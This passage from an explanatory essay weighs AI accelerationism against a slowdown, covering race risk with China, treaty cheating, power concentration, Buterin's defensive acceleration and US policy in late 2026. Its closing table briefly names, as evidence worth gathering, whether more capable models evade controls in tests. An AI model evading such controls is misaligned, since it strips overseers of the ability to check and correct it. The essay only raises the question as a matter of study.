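Accelerationists can answer that the companies found the faults, paused and improved their precautions without a new law. The pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks, but not that it would stop for a year while a rival caught up.

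### What accelerationists reply

Opponents of a slowdown often argue that it would hand the United States' lead to China. The argument is sound if the rival is more reckless and close behind. Suppose that superintelligence from an American company has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, that going slower would cut this to 5 percent, and that a rival's system would have a 20 percent chance. If slowing down gives the rival a one in two chance of finishing first, the total risk rises to 12.5 percent. If the rival's chance is one in four, the total falls to 8.75 percent. In this example, a unilateral slowdown lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first is below one in three.

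An agreement that both countries kept would avoid the problem. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, as saying that China is worried about extinction too, and that giving up on diplomacy this early would be a mistake. But Bostrom warns that either side might cheat by moving its work into secret programmes. It is still unclear whether inspectors could detect this, which is one reason the "Pacing the Frontier" signers asked for better tools.

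Another objection is that controls concentrate power. To enforce a pause, someone has to monitor chips, data centres and researchers, and Bostrom thinks this could push the world toward totalitarianism. An exemption for national security could also move AI into military projects that the public can't oversee. Governments already have some of this power. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

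Unrestricted development could also concentrate power. Ord expects automated research to widen the gap between the leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind, so the winner might take everything. The e/acc founders hope competition will keep any company from becoming too strong, but it would fail to do so if one system pulled that far ahead.

Accelerationists also say that AI becomes safer through use, because users discover faults that developers missed. Bostrom gives this some support, arguing that if chips and algorithms kept improving during a long pause, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended, and people would have no experience with the systems in between. Ord worries about haste for the same reason, since it could make the jumps between models larger. If people learn to handle stronger AI by using weaker AI first, they need enough time with each system, so the argument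 supports steady progress more than maximum speed.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposed a middle position, defensive acceleration (d/acc), in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology usually does great harm, but he doesn't trust the market to choose the right technologies by itself. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software that is hard to break into. He also favours defences that people can run for themselves, so that no central authority has to protect everyone.

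Better safety research would give both sides something they want, because people could have the benefits sooner and with less danger. In Bostrom's model, if safety work cut an initial risk of 50 percent by half every year instead of by a tenth, the best wait before launch would fall from 9.4 years to 3.9, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 percent to 3 percent.

The difficulty is that many technologies can be used for both defense and attack. An AI that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair them or help an attacker use them. Vaccines and air filters would reduce the harm from an engineered virus, but they wouldn't make a superintelligence do what people want. In a 2025 follow-up essay, Buterin therefore considered a stronger measure in case legal liability proved too weak. Governments would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent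 for a year or two in an emergency. That would require some of the central control he otherwise hopes to avoid.

### The politics at the end of 2026

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". Trump promised around the same time never to "stifle" AI. Four days before the accord, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries, according to Axios. Neither the accord nor the arrangements with China limit how fast anyone can develop AI.

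Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much stricter rules. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause the development of advanced AI until federal safety rules were in place, and create a new cabinet-level agency. After the November elections, Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to act. The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

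Pressure for action grew in late November. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to it. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, replied in a social media post quoted by Common Dreams that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the United States negotiates with China. In London, opponents of AI development held a March Against AI Extinction.

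Some critics of the industry think this debate is about the wrong danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein told her followers that there was no risk of superintelligence and that the danger came from "technofascists", the people who control the technology. Someone who agrees with her might still want strict limits on AI companies, but a treaty that only banned superintelligence would do little about surveillance or automated weapons.

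### Facts on which the choice depends

Part of the dispute is about questions of value, such as how much future generations count and whether anyone may take a risk on behalf of people who haven't agreed to it. Evidence can't settle those questions, but it could narrow the factual disagreements in the table.

| Question | Answer that favours haste | Answer that favours slowing down | Evidence that would help |
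|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is superintelligence to cause a catastrophe? | Very unlikely | Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, or more | Whether more capable models evade controls more often in tests |
| How much safer would waiting make it? | Very little, until the system exists | A lot, through work on existing models | Whether safety methods developed on one model still work on the next |
| Would AI soon give people much longer lives? | Yes, by decades | No, or only after long trials | Controlled trials of treatments against ageing |
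| Would rival countries slow down too? | No, or they would cheat | Yes, and inspectors could check | A trial agreement with inspections of data centres |
| Would other dangers grow during a delay? | Yes, and superintelligence could reduce them | No, or existing tools could manage them | How well defences against cyberattacks and pandemics keep up with the threats |
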